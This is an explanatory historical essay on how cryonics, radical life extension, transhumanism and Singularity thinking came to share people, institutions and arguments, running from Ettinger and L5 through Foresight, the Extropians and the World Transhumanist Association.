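# Why the cryonics, life-extension, transhumanist and Singularity movements came to be grouped together

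## What are cryonics, life extension, transhumanism and the Singularity?

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. Radical life extension is the aim of slowing, stopping or reversing ageing so that people live far beyond the present maximum lifespan. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic limits of the human body and mind. The Singularity is a point at which machines more intelligent than people make further change too fast or too strange to foresee. Between the 1960s and the 2010s these four causes came to share members, donors, conferences and critics.

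Cryonics is a service people can buy, life extension is a research aim, transhumanism is largely a moral position, and the Singularity is a forecast. Their supporters therefore do quite different things and could be wrong in quite different ways.

### Cryonics

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched cryonics with *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962. Chemical activity practically stops at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and Ettinger reasoned that a frozen body could be kept at that temperature until medicine could repair both the freezing damage and whatever had killed the patient. Only around 500 people worldwide have been frozen so far (Fortune, 2024), and none of them has been revived.

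The modern case for cryonics depends on preserving the information in the brain. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues, who work in the field, concede in their research plan *Biostasis* (2024) that nobody can yet preserve a human being reversibly and that this will probably not change soon. They argue that if the brain's structure holds a person's memories and personality, and if the procedure keeps enough of that structure, some future technology might restore the person even from badly damaged tissue. Restoration would fail if too much structure had been lost for the repaired brain to be the same person's, a condition that people in the field call information-theoretic death.

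Supporters of cryonics sign a contract and arrange to pay for their preservation. At Alcor, an Arizona non-profit, the *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* run to 24 pages. Most members take out life insurance that names Alcor as beneficiary, and Alcor puts a large part of the money into a common trust whose investment income pays for storage. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival* gives the minimum as $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head. Members also pay annual dues, which *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a 2025 price comparison, lists as $450 at the age of thirty and $1,200 at eighty. The rival Cryonics Institute charges its lifetime members $28,000, but that excludes the team that waits at the bedside and starts work as soon as a doctor has pronounced death. With such a team, the total is about $106,000.

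*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, a set of answers by optimistic, mostly libertarian transhumanists of the 1990s, describes a test of cryonics proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. A number of patients would be frozen, and after 150 years doctors would see how many they could revive, with the patients' unfrozen contemporaries as the control group. Readers need only decide which group to join. The proposal is funny, but it is a poor test because nobody now alive will see the result and a believer could always ask for another century.

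Merkle also popularised a table of outcomes in which people live only if they sign up and cryonics works. On an ordinary expected-value calculation, signing up is worthwhile only if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of revival, *V* the value of the further life and *C* the cost of signing up. The table does not give any of these three values.

Scientists can already test whether preservation keeps what matters, and the evidence that it does has improved. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories. The team loaded slices 350 micrometres thick with chemicals that make water set as glass instead of ice, cooled them to −196 °C and stored them for up to seven days. After rewarming, the neurons responded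 again, and the connections between them still grew stronger after bursts of stimulation, a process many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. The team's measure of this strengthening was 138 per cent in the stored slices and 158 per cent in fresh ones, but with seven or eight slices in each group, chance could explain the difference.

A thin brain slice from a healthy mouse differs greatly from a whole human brain after cardiac arrest. The evidence that memory survives storage and revival comes from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which retained learned behaviour. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a person. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by the researcher who ran the worm study, notes that nobody has independently replicated it.

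Neuroscientists also do not agree on exactly what cryonics must preserve. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of these, 70.5 per cent agreed that patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses chiefly maintain long-term memory, but they reached no consensus on which physical features are critical. (Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes cryonics.) In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 27.9 per cent of the doctors surveyed called some form of revival plausible and 47 per cent called it implausible. Cryonics remains unproven, but part of it can be tested, and nobody has yet shown that part to be hopeless.

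### How anyone would be revived

Three further ideas recur whenever supporters explain what the future technology might be.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build or repair things molecule by molecule. Hibbert and colleagues describe robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its proteins and DNA, and one contributor guessed that these robots were 20 or 25 years away. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, held that such machines are impossible outside biology.

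Mind uploading means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the person continues there. One method would be to scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result as software. In another, tiny computers would replace the neurons one at a time so that the person's consciousness is never interrupted.

The pattern view of identity holds that a person survives if the information that makes up their mind survives, whatever carries it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a version held by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls it "patternism". People who accept the view can regard an uploaded mind as the same person, while those who doubt it see a copy of someone who has died. Cryonicists disagree about the view, and McKenzie and colleagues report that many in their field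 think the whole body is essential to identity.

### Life extension and transhumanism

People hoped for much longer lives long before there were laboratories. The French Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet asked whether the span between birth and natural death might lengthen without any fixed limit. The modern life-extension movement deals with people who are still alive, and its advocates ask supporters to fund or conduct research on ageing.

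The best-known target of life extension is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. If someone has *L* years left and medicine adds *g* years for each year that passes, then while *g* is below one, the remaining time shrinks by 1 − *g* a year and runs out after *L*/(1 − *g*) years. Someone with thirty years left and a gain of half a year annually would therefore live another sixty. Once *g* passes one, the expected date of death moves away faster than the person approaches it, though an accident could still kill them. A prediction that medicine will reach this point by a given year can be proved wrong, because statisticians can measure *g*. Decades without progress would make the wider aim look remote, but only a demonstration that no treatment can slow human ageing would rule it out.

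Transhumanism aims to extend life and improve memory, mood, senses and intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957 for humanity "transcending itself", and the philosopher Max More gave it its modern definition. More and Tom Morrow organised extropianism, the branch to which the FAQ belongs, around five principles with the mnemonic "Best do it so!": boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

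Transhumanists mostly argue that the law should permit enhancement, that doctors should offer it safely and that everybody should be able to get it. No experiment could refute the claim that people should be free to improve themselves. The claim that they are able to do so can be tested, but it could be true without uploading or molecular machines. Embryo screening and drugs that affect mood or attention are enough to start a dispute over enhancement.

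### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The term has since taken on more meanings, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), reduced the main ones to three in a 2007 post for the institute.

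The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that quotations of the passage often omit.

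Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence leads on average to *k* more of similar size. If *k* is one half, the first improvement leads to a total of two, including itself, and the process dies out. If *k* stays above one, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. Evidence that *k* remains below one would count against an explosion, but there may be several feedback loops to measure. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production.

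For Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, the Singularity was essentially a limit on foresight. Predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing as well as the computer, and predicting a world run by superhuman minds would likewise require being as intelligent as they are. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways such minds might arise: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improved human brains. Vinge said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also describes what failure would look like. Hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

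Ray Kurzweil's Singularity depends on accelerating change. Any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a successor takes over, and Kurzweil holds that the whole succession follows an exponential curve. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final rate gives a similar figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s and people to live as long as they want. The chapter also predicts that devices in the 2020s will make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but no such device existed by late 2026.

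Hibbert and colleagues show how such dates are calculated. They estimate that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. For the cost of one engineer, a buyer in 1998 could get about a hundred personal computers with a combined 2 × 10¹² bits per second. The gap is a factor of 50,000, or a little under sixteen doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, machines catch up around 2030. This estimate assumes that AI lacks raw computing power. The Singularity Institute rejected that assumption because it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight.

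Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of the three ideas support one another, while the strong forms conflict. A smooth forecast of progress to 2099 contradicts both the claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable and the claim that an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for human timescales.

Definitions of a Singularitarian also differ in how much they require a person to do. Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. In the stricter sense, a Singularitarian works to bring the Singularity about or make it go well, in practice by doing or funding AI research. The Singularity Institute did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come, and wanted to work out how to make its consequences good. Good's forecast had a date and failed. A bare assertion that the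 Singularity is inevitable deserves less credit than a dated forecast because it can't be shown to be wrong.

### Three ways of being grouped

People who say that these causes "go together" may mean quite different things. Some may mean that the claims support one another, so that accepting one makes another more likely or more attractive. For example, Drexler's machines, if they worked, would help both people who are ageing and people who have been frozen. Others may mean that the causes share people, money and institutions. Tomorrow.bio, a European company that sells cryopreservation, also lists a "Lifespan Extension Program", and one contributor to the extropian FAQ names cryonics, life extension and artificial intelligence among the things that extropians tend to advocate, along with space development and "smart drugs".

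Or it may mean only that outsiders classify them together. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, Yudkowsky complained of people who had read about a newspaper article on the Singularity and took from it only the idea that some nerds had found a religion. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a sceptical Scientific American blogger compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. The recent acronym TESCREAL groups transhumanism and the Singularity with several newer movements.

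Groups can share people and resources, their ideas can support each other, or outsiders can class them together, and any of these can be true without the others. A choir and a chess club in a small town may share a hall, a treasurer and half their members, but their activities are unrelated and nobody considers them one movement. Continental drift and evolution support each other, since matching fossils turn up on coasts now separated by an ocean, but geologists and zoologists keep their own societies. Sceptics group astrology with homeopathy even where their practitioners have never met.

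The possible explanations for the grouping of cryonics, life extension, transhumanism and the Singularity lead to different predictions. If the arguments for these causes connected them, people who came to one on their own should have tended to reason their way to the rest. If friendship, money and mailing lists brought the movements together, the overlap should follow who knew whom and weaken when their institutions separate. If critics mainly created the grouping, a count of members should find far fewer people holding several of these beliefs than the critics suppose.

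## How did these causes come to share people and organisations before 2000?

In 1962 two Americans independently proposed freezing the dead. Robert Ettinger had had the idea since reading a story in a 1931 issue of *Amazing Stories*, and he mailed his self-published book to 200 people listed in *Who's Who in America*. Evan Cooper published *Immortality: Physically, Scientifically, Now* under a pseudonym. Ettinger became the famous one because Doubleday reissued his book in 1964, after Isaac Asimov had vouched for its scientific assumptions, although Asimov thought the idea socially undesirable.

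Cooper founded the Life Extension Society, the first cryonics organisation. Most accounts date it to 1964, though Best's *A History of Cryonics* gives December 1963. The society kept a mailing list and a network of local coordinators, and people who met through them went on to start cryonics groups in New York and in northern and southern California. Cooper became discouraged, took up sailing and disappeared at sea.

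### The first cryonics societies

Cryonics and life extension were not yet separate movements when Cooper named his society, so the name does not show an alliance between them. Karl Werner, a New York designer, coined the word "cryonics" only in 1965. Once the causes had separate organisations, Saul Kent, who had founded the Cryonics Society of New York with Werner and Curtis Henderson, did much to connect them through funding. In 1982 his associates Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw had a bestseller with *Life Extension*. They gave Kent the many letters they received from readers, and he turned the addresses into a mailing list for a business selling food supplements. The profits went to a non-profit, the Life Extension Foundation. Best, who used to run the Cryonics Institute and later worked for the foundation, reports that millions of dollars from it helped to build Alcor and paid for research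 on preserving tissue. Customers who bought supplements only to stay healthy were therefore helping to fund cryonics.

Alcor came out of a quarrel in southern California between Fred and Linda Chamberlain and the Cryonics Society of California. Fred, a space engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, got to know Linda, his future wife, in 1970, when both were helping to organise a national cryonics conference. In *History*, Chamberlain and Chamberlain (2004) attribute their attraction mainly to a love of the outdoors and a shared leaning towards Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of reason and self-interest. They wrote a detailed manual of cryonics procedure, but they came to distrust the society, whose president, a television repairman named Robert Nelson, would not show them where he kept the patients. Their distrust proved justified in 1979, when journalists entered a vault in a Chatsworth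 cemetery and found nine badly decomposed bodies.

The Chamberlains had founded their own group, the Alcor Society for Solid State Hypothermia, in 1972. They were in a hurry because Fred's father was frail after a stroke. Nelson's society told its members to stay away, so the couple found most of their recruits through the Free Enterprise Institute, where Andrew Galambos taught a radical free-market doctrine and spoke in favour of preserving the body after death. A few years later Jerry Leaf, a medical researcher who became one of Alcor's most important technicians, answered a Bay Area cryonics company's advertisement in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Cryonics groups in California were therefore finding members among libertarians well over a decade before anyone wrote down a philosophy that combined cryonics with libertarianism.

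### Transhumans and space colonies

Medicine that could repair a frozen body could presumably do much else. In *Man into Superman* (1972), Ettinger moved on from reviving people to improving them, and discussed ways technology might alter the human organism. The book used the word "transhuman", which was already in circulation. Hughes (2002) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, based on an account from the artist Natasha Vita-More, that the Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary had been using the word since 1966, when he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York.

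Esfandiary, who later changed his name to FM-2030, used "transhuman" to mean a "transitional human", someone whose habits and technology already pointed beyond the species. His broad criteria included prostheses and in vitro fertilisation, but also plastic surgery, frequent travel and a rejection of traditional family values. He never properly explained why the last three brought someone closer to posthumanity. In his politics, which he called "UpWing", he looked forward to automated work, electronic democracy and world government. He counted cryonics researchers among the revolutionaries of the age, together with geneticists and cosmonauts. The later movement kept the word but mostly ignored his politics. FM-2030 was part of that movement himself, having befriended Vita-More in the early 1980s and then the Californians who gathered around her future husband, Max More.

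Suspended animation linked cryonics to space colonies. It had long been the standard way for science-fiction characters to reach distant stars, and in the early 1960s medical researchers seriously discussed slowing astronauts' metabolism for long flights. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016), a dissertation based on cryonicists' private archives, traces ties between early cryonics and NASA's work on adapting the human body to space.

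The more important connection was the L5 Society. In 1969 the physicist Gerard O'Neill asked his best Princeton students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He came to think that people should build settlements in open space, and two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the society in Tucson to promote the plan. (L5 is one of the points near the Earth and Moon where an object can stay in a stable position.) In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray (2012) puts the society's membership at no more than about 5,000, over two-thirds of them under 35 and most of them single men.

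Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist and advocate of LSD, tried to combine space travel and longer life in a single programme. His slogan was SMI²LE, for "space migration, intelligence increase, life extension". The Outline traces it to his book *Terra II* (1974), and he began to campaign for it after leaving prison in 1976. Leary's *Space Migration* records a talk in Tucson in which he called himself an agent of the L5 Society and said that the three aims "emerge together". He also gave an interview to *Reason*, the magazine in which the cryonics company advertised. In that interview, Riggenbach's *Timothy Leary's New Trip*, he called himself "very much a libertarian" and promised that within five years science could assure people of a longer lifespan "leading to immortality".

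Leary made the earliest clear attempt to promote these causes together, but it seems to have achieved little. A small group in Berkeley took up the idea. O'Neill, who wanted Congress and NASA to take him seriously, carefully kept his distance.

L5 did more by giving people somewhere to meet. CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on an anthropology blog, describes the society as the place where Henson brought plans for space, Saul Kent brought plans for suspended animation, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky added mind uploading. Cynthia Kenyon, later famous for doubling the lifespan of a worm, also attended in the early days. The post gives no dates for these encounters, so it doesn't show who persuaded whom. According to the post, though, Eric Drexler, then a student, learned of cryonics there before he had written anything about molecular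 machines.

### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Drexler began as a space enthusiast. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he worked as O'Neill's research assistant, helped to organise L5 and wrote about asteroid mining and solar sails. In 1977 he predicted that he probably would not die on this planet. He published his first paper on building with molecules in 1981. By 1984, two years before *Engines of Creation*, Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* was naming "molecular engineering" as one way doctors might revive its patients. Until then, cryonicists had mostly pointed to the general progress of medicine without explaining how revival would work.

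*Engines of Creation* has a chapter on cryonics and also covers artificial intelligence, life extension and space. Minsky wrote the introduction. Drexler had sent drafts to friends interested in each of these subjects, and McCray reads the acknowledgements as a record of how much their circles overlapped. Drexler later spoke at cryonics conferences.

Alcor's membership grew slowly and steadily until the mid-1980s and then rose sharply. Cryonicists often give *Engines* as a reason, along with publicity from a court case and from experiments in which researchers chilled dogs and revived them. But the Cryonics Institute, which Ettinger had founded in Michigan in 1976, had no such spurt until the internet arrived in the 1990s. Drexler's argument applied just as well to a body in Michigan as to one in California, so if it alone had brought people in, both organisations should have grown. The difference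 suggests that where the book's readers lived and whom they knew also mattered, although Alcor was doing more research and getting far more press attention.

In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, another L5 veteran, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare the world for nanotechnology. They recruited first from the space movement because those were the people they knew. The space entrepreneur Jim Bennett, who helped them, recalled that they treated L5 as "a mine for lessons learned" and did not want another mass movement. Foresight held its first major conference at Stanford in 1989. Its money came partly from software millionaires, including John Walker of Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus, and partly from ordinary programmers who had made money when their employers went public and gave a few thousand dollars each.

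Foresight was planned as an institute for nanotechnology, and its links with cryonics came through the people involved. Minsky and the physicist Gerald Feinberg publicly supported cryonics and served on the institute's board. Some of the programmers working on Xanadu, an early hypertext project for which Drexler was a consultant, had signed up to be frozen, and the *San Jose Mercury News* profiled them as "nerds on ice". There is no sign that the founders sought the connection as a strategy, and it did not help their standing with scientists; a Stanford engineering professor called Drexler "too far out" in 1991.

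Cryonicists risked less by associating with unconventional groups, because scientists in the closest field had already excluded them. The Society for Cryobiology, the professional body for scientists who study life at low temperatures, adopted a bylaw that barred cryonicists from membership, and in 1985 it refused to publish research by Alcor's Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf. Researchers who wanted to discuss freezing people had to do so elsewhere, and the people around Foresight were willing to listen.

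### What Ed Regis found

Ed Regis, a philosophy professor turned science writer, came across this network by accident. In the late 1980s he was planning a book about people with the most extreme ideas that broke no known law of physics, and his proposal to the publisher did not mention cryonics. Then he interviewed Robert Truax, an engineer who wanted to put the first person into space in a private rocket. Truax mentioned in passing that he would like to have his head frozen when he had the money.

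Regis told this story in an interview with Alcor's magazine. Henson (1992) posted that interview online in *Cryonics background material available*, with two reviews of the finished book, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990). The interview with Truax took place on 7 January 1988, the same day the authorities in Riverside, California, took Mike Darwin in for questioning about a severed head.

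The head belonged to Saul Kent's mother, Dora. Kent had brought her to Alcor's building when she was terminally ill. She died there, and the staff removed her head for preservation. The coroner first recorded a natural death, then changed the ruling to homicide because the body contained a barbiturate. Alcor said its team had given the drug after legal death to protect the brain, and had then restarted her circulation, which spread the drug through her body. Deputies and a SWAT team searched the premises, but the staff had moved the head to a place they never disclosed. Alcor later sued for false arrest and illegal seizure and won.

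Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a legal declaration in Alcor's favour when it went to court to stop the coroner from dissecting the brain. He had written about moving a human mind into a robot body, and his declaration gave Alcor an argument about uploading to use as legal evidence that a frozen brain might still matter.

The people Regis wrote about often knew one another. Henson, the co-founder of L5, appeared in the book as a space activist, a lecturer on nanotechnology and a cryonicist who had decided it would be stupid to be one of the last people to die. Alcor's reviewers suggested that the book might as well have Henson's name in the title. One of them, Steve Bridge, praised Regis as the first outside writer to understand that cryonics was "only part of a larger subculture".

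Regis's book is good evidence that the links existed before critics drew attention to them, because he had no stake in the matter. He was content with his body and his farm, did not want to become a computer program, and said that the main obstacle to signing up with Alcor was "all the goddam forms". But he chose his subjects for being extreme, and at least in the case of cryonics he followed one introduction to the next. That method will find well-connected people and miss L5 members who cared only about rockets, so the book cannot show how common it was to combine these interests.

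Other people were already treating these ideas as a set. In *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, a review for the *Whole Earth Review*, Rheingold listed cryonics, space colonies, nanotechnology and the copying of minds into computers as "technology cults", and said that the magazine and its predecessors had helped to spread them. Stewart Brand, who founded these publications, had paid for O'Neill's first conference and was among the first to join Foresight's board.

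### The Extropians

Max More came to the other causes from cryonics. Born Max O'Connor in Britain, he became interested in life extension while studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. In 1988 he moved to the University of Southern California to take a doctorate in philosophy. He told Regis that he changed his surname to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static".

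That summer More and a fellow graduate student, Tom Morrow, produced fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, their word for the opposite of entropy. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space, uploading and alternative social systems, and from the start it listed libertarian politics among its subjects. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Moravec gave the main address and Drexler also spoke. Regis attended, and his article for *Wired* that year made the group far better known. By 1997 the magazine had several thousand subscribers.

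The institute's FAQ shows how closely linked the causes had become. Its contributors joke that being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you, and that the worst is dying without being frozen. They say that "many" extropians had arranged to be frozen but give no figure. Their most common guess for the beginning of the Singularity was about 2035. They describe it both as Vinge's limit on foresight and, alternatively, as the period when technology advances fastest, before physical limits slow it down. They add that a horizon of Vinge's sort should recede as people approach it.

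The reading list that Hibbert and colleagues reproduce has ten books, including *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children* on uploading, Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, David Friedman's case for a society without a state, and Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*. Regis wrote his book to describe some eccentrics, but within a few years newcomers were reading it to find out what they were joining.

Many people who later became prominent spent time on the list. Its more thoughtful regulars included Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson wanted people to bet on scientific questions so that the odds would show what was likely to be true, and he worked out what might happen to society if uploading succeeded. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) put Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers. The Swedish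 philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the same circle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the youngest, proposed to first build a machine cleverer than people and let it solve the other problems, while More concentrated on longer life and Moravec on robots. Discussions on a separate "Singularitarian" list he ran led to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000.

Hughes notes that most self-described extropians had never met another one and took part only by email, though small groups did gather in California, Washington and Boston. In the L5 years, an enthusiast had needed to know someone involved or at least live near a chapter. After 1991, anyone with an internet connection could read cryonicists, nanotechnologists and AI researchers arguing with one another.

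Few people, if any, set out to merge these causes before 1988 and succeeded. Leary tried, but the person he most needed avoided him. Cooper was organising cryonicists, Drexler and Peterson were promoting nanotechnology, and Kent was raising money for his own cause. The overlap arose because Henson, Drexler, Kent, Minsky, Moravec and perhaps a few dozen others repeatedly attended the same events, including the Life Extension Festivals that the Chamberlains hosted at Lake Tahoe from 1979 to 1986. McCray finds that some people moved from one enthusiasm to another over the years, so a person could link two groups without having both interests at once.

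More and Morrow deliberately brought these causes together. They gave the combination a name, a set of principles and a forum for debate, and Sandberg observed in 1994 that the extropian version of transhumanism had spread further than its rivals mainly because it organised its followers better. But the two graduate students' audience already existed, and the speakers at their first conference had known the cryonics world for years. If More had stayed in Oxford, Alcor, Foresight and the old L5 crowd would still have shared members, though probably without a common philosophy, and fewer people outside California would have heard of them.

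### The World Transhumanist Association

The extropians' politics put off people who liked their technology. "Spontaneous order", the last of their five principles, drew on Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek, and in practice it meant leaving nearly everything to markets, with almost no role for government. Goertzel, an AI researcher who was sympathetic but uneasy, recalls a friend on the list arguing, only half joking, that companies should meter air and let those who could not pay suffocate. When the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of intelligent robots, Moravec replied that it did not matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, introduced the group to British readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

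Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 (Hughes gives 1997). They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of any political view and that universities might respect. Several dozen people in Europe and America drafted its Transhumanist Declaration and a long FAQ, and published the first versions in 1999. Others also contributed, but Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce and the feminist writer Kathryn Aegis had more influence on both documents.

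The opening article of the Declaration looks forward to redesigning the human condition, including the inevitability of ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, and "our confinement to the planet earth". These were Leary's three causes a quarter of a century earlier, and the Declaration adds an end to suffering. Its disagreement with the extropians was about the risks, politics and ethics surrounding these aims. The Declaration warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could make intelligent life extinct, calls for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and extends moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals and machines. It supports no political party. The FAQ goes further and suggests that a society troubled by unequal access to enhancement could tax and redistribute, and perhaps pay for genetic improvements through social security.

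Hughes is the main source for this quarrel, but he also took part in it. He was a left-wing critic of the extropians and became the association's secretary. His claim that extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe is too sweeping, since they admired Drexler, who had written at length about the dangers of molecular machines. Hughes also cites a 2002 survey of people on the extropian list, in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, even though More had by then softened the doctrine. A new version of the principles replaced "spontaneous order" with an "open society" under the rule of law. Hughes dates this change to 2000 and treats it partly as a response to the newcomers, but *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration", has a copyright date two years earlier. More was therefore changing his mind while the association was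 still drafting its own declaration.

The split between the organisations had ended by 2002, when the association had about 1,500 basic members and the Extropy Institute, after a tense start, had formally affiliated with it. Neither side had asked the other to give up cryonics, uploading or longer life. In January 2011, after several years of management turnover, Alcor appointed Max More president and chief executive.

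## Does believing in one give a reason to believe in the others?

The people who met through L5, Alcor and the extropian list also had arguments for connecting their causes. Eric Drexler set out the central one in May 1985 at the Lake Tahoe Life Extension Festival, in a talk later printed as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985). He began with molecular machines, deliberately leaving out longer life, then turned to what they could do for ageing bodies and finally for frozen ones. He explained that people resist when asked outright whether they want to avoid death, but that those who became interested in molecular machines for their uses in computing or space would find that radical life extension followed. He recommended this "indirect approach" for selling cryonics. Drexler had therefore thought about the connection as a matter of strategy a year before he co-founded the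 Foresight Institute.

An effective way to promote an idea can be a poor reason to believe it. Some of the links between these causes are much stronger than others.

### Repair at the molecular scale

Cryonics depends on molecular repair more than the other causes do. Ralph Merkle argued in *The Molecular Repair of the Brain*, an article in *Cryonics* (1994), that freezing probably does more damage than tissue can mend by itself, so the displaced atoms in a frozen brain have to be put back from outside.

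*Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three ways to revive cryonics patients, all using equipment that does not exist. Robots about two microns across could tunnel through the frozen blood vessels and repair the tissue in place. Alternatively, a machine could take the brain apart while recording every atom, computers could correct the damage in the record, and another machine could build a repaired brain from it. Or a computer could run the corrected record as software. Merkle calculates that an array of scanning tips 100 nanometres apart would scan about a millimetre of brain a day, or a whole brain in roughly 100 days.

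The robots proposed for reviving frozen patients could also treat the living. In *A Cryopreservation Revival Scenario Using Molecular Nanotechnology* (2008), Merkle and Freitas describe one replacing the damaged chromosomes in a cell, and expect such machines to prevent disease and ageing. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), a blog post urging readers to sign up for cryonics, Yudkowsky calls reversing ageing "almost trivial by comparison" with reviving a frozen patient. Belief in cryonic revival supports belief in life extension much more than the reverse. A technology that could restore a brain after decades in liquid nitrogen could probably restore an old one that was still working, but a drug that slows ageing does nothing for frozen patients.

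In these arguments, artificial intelligence would design the other technologies. Drexler told his audience in 1985 that genetic engineers could already make any protein they liked, but had trouble knowing which ones to want. He expected design software and robotics to start shortening engineering timetables in twenty years, give or take ten. Others took the idea much further. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, describes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thought they only had to stay alive until someone built the first superhuman AI, because it could be persuaded to develop mind uploading immediately.

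A Singularity would therefore be useful to cryonicists, but they do not need one. In Merkle's 2018 plan, AI has the fairly modest job of cleaning up scan data with deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Frozen patients can also wait a long time for repair. According to Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?*, background radiation takes about 6,000 years to add up to a dose that would kill a living person. A wait of three hundred years instead of thirty would mainly affect the organisation storing the patients, which would have to keep buying liquid nitrogen.

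Even cryonics' dependence on molecular repair could weaken. If researchers learned to store and rewarm a whole brain, as they have done with slices of mouse hippocampus, future patients would need only a cure for whatever was killing them. Those already frozen would still need molecular repair robots or something equally powerful.

Cryonics has also gained credibility from related fields. CASTAC gives the examples of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for molecular machines, and the use of cooling in emergency medicine. Both made cryonics sound less eccentric, but neither is much evidence that it will work, because the prize-winning machines do not repair cells and hospitals cool patients without freezing them.

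### Staying alive until the next treatment

People alive today need only a treatment for ageing that keeps them going until a better one arrives, not a complete cure. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, first explained this idea fully in *Escape Velocity* (2004), using the risk of death at each age. At the ages when most people die, the risk rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, people would grow older without becoming more likely to die. Someone with a 2 per cent risk this year would face 2.2 per cent next year at today's rates, but the improvement would bring that down to 1.98 per cent.

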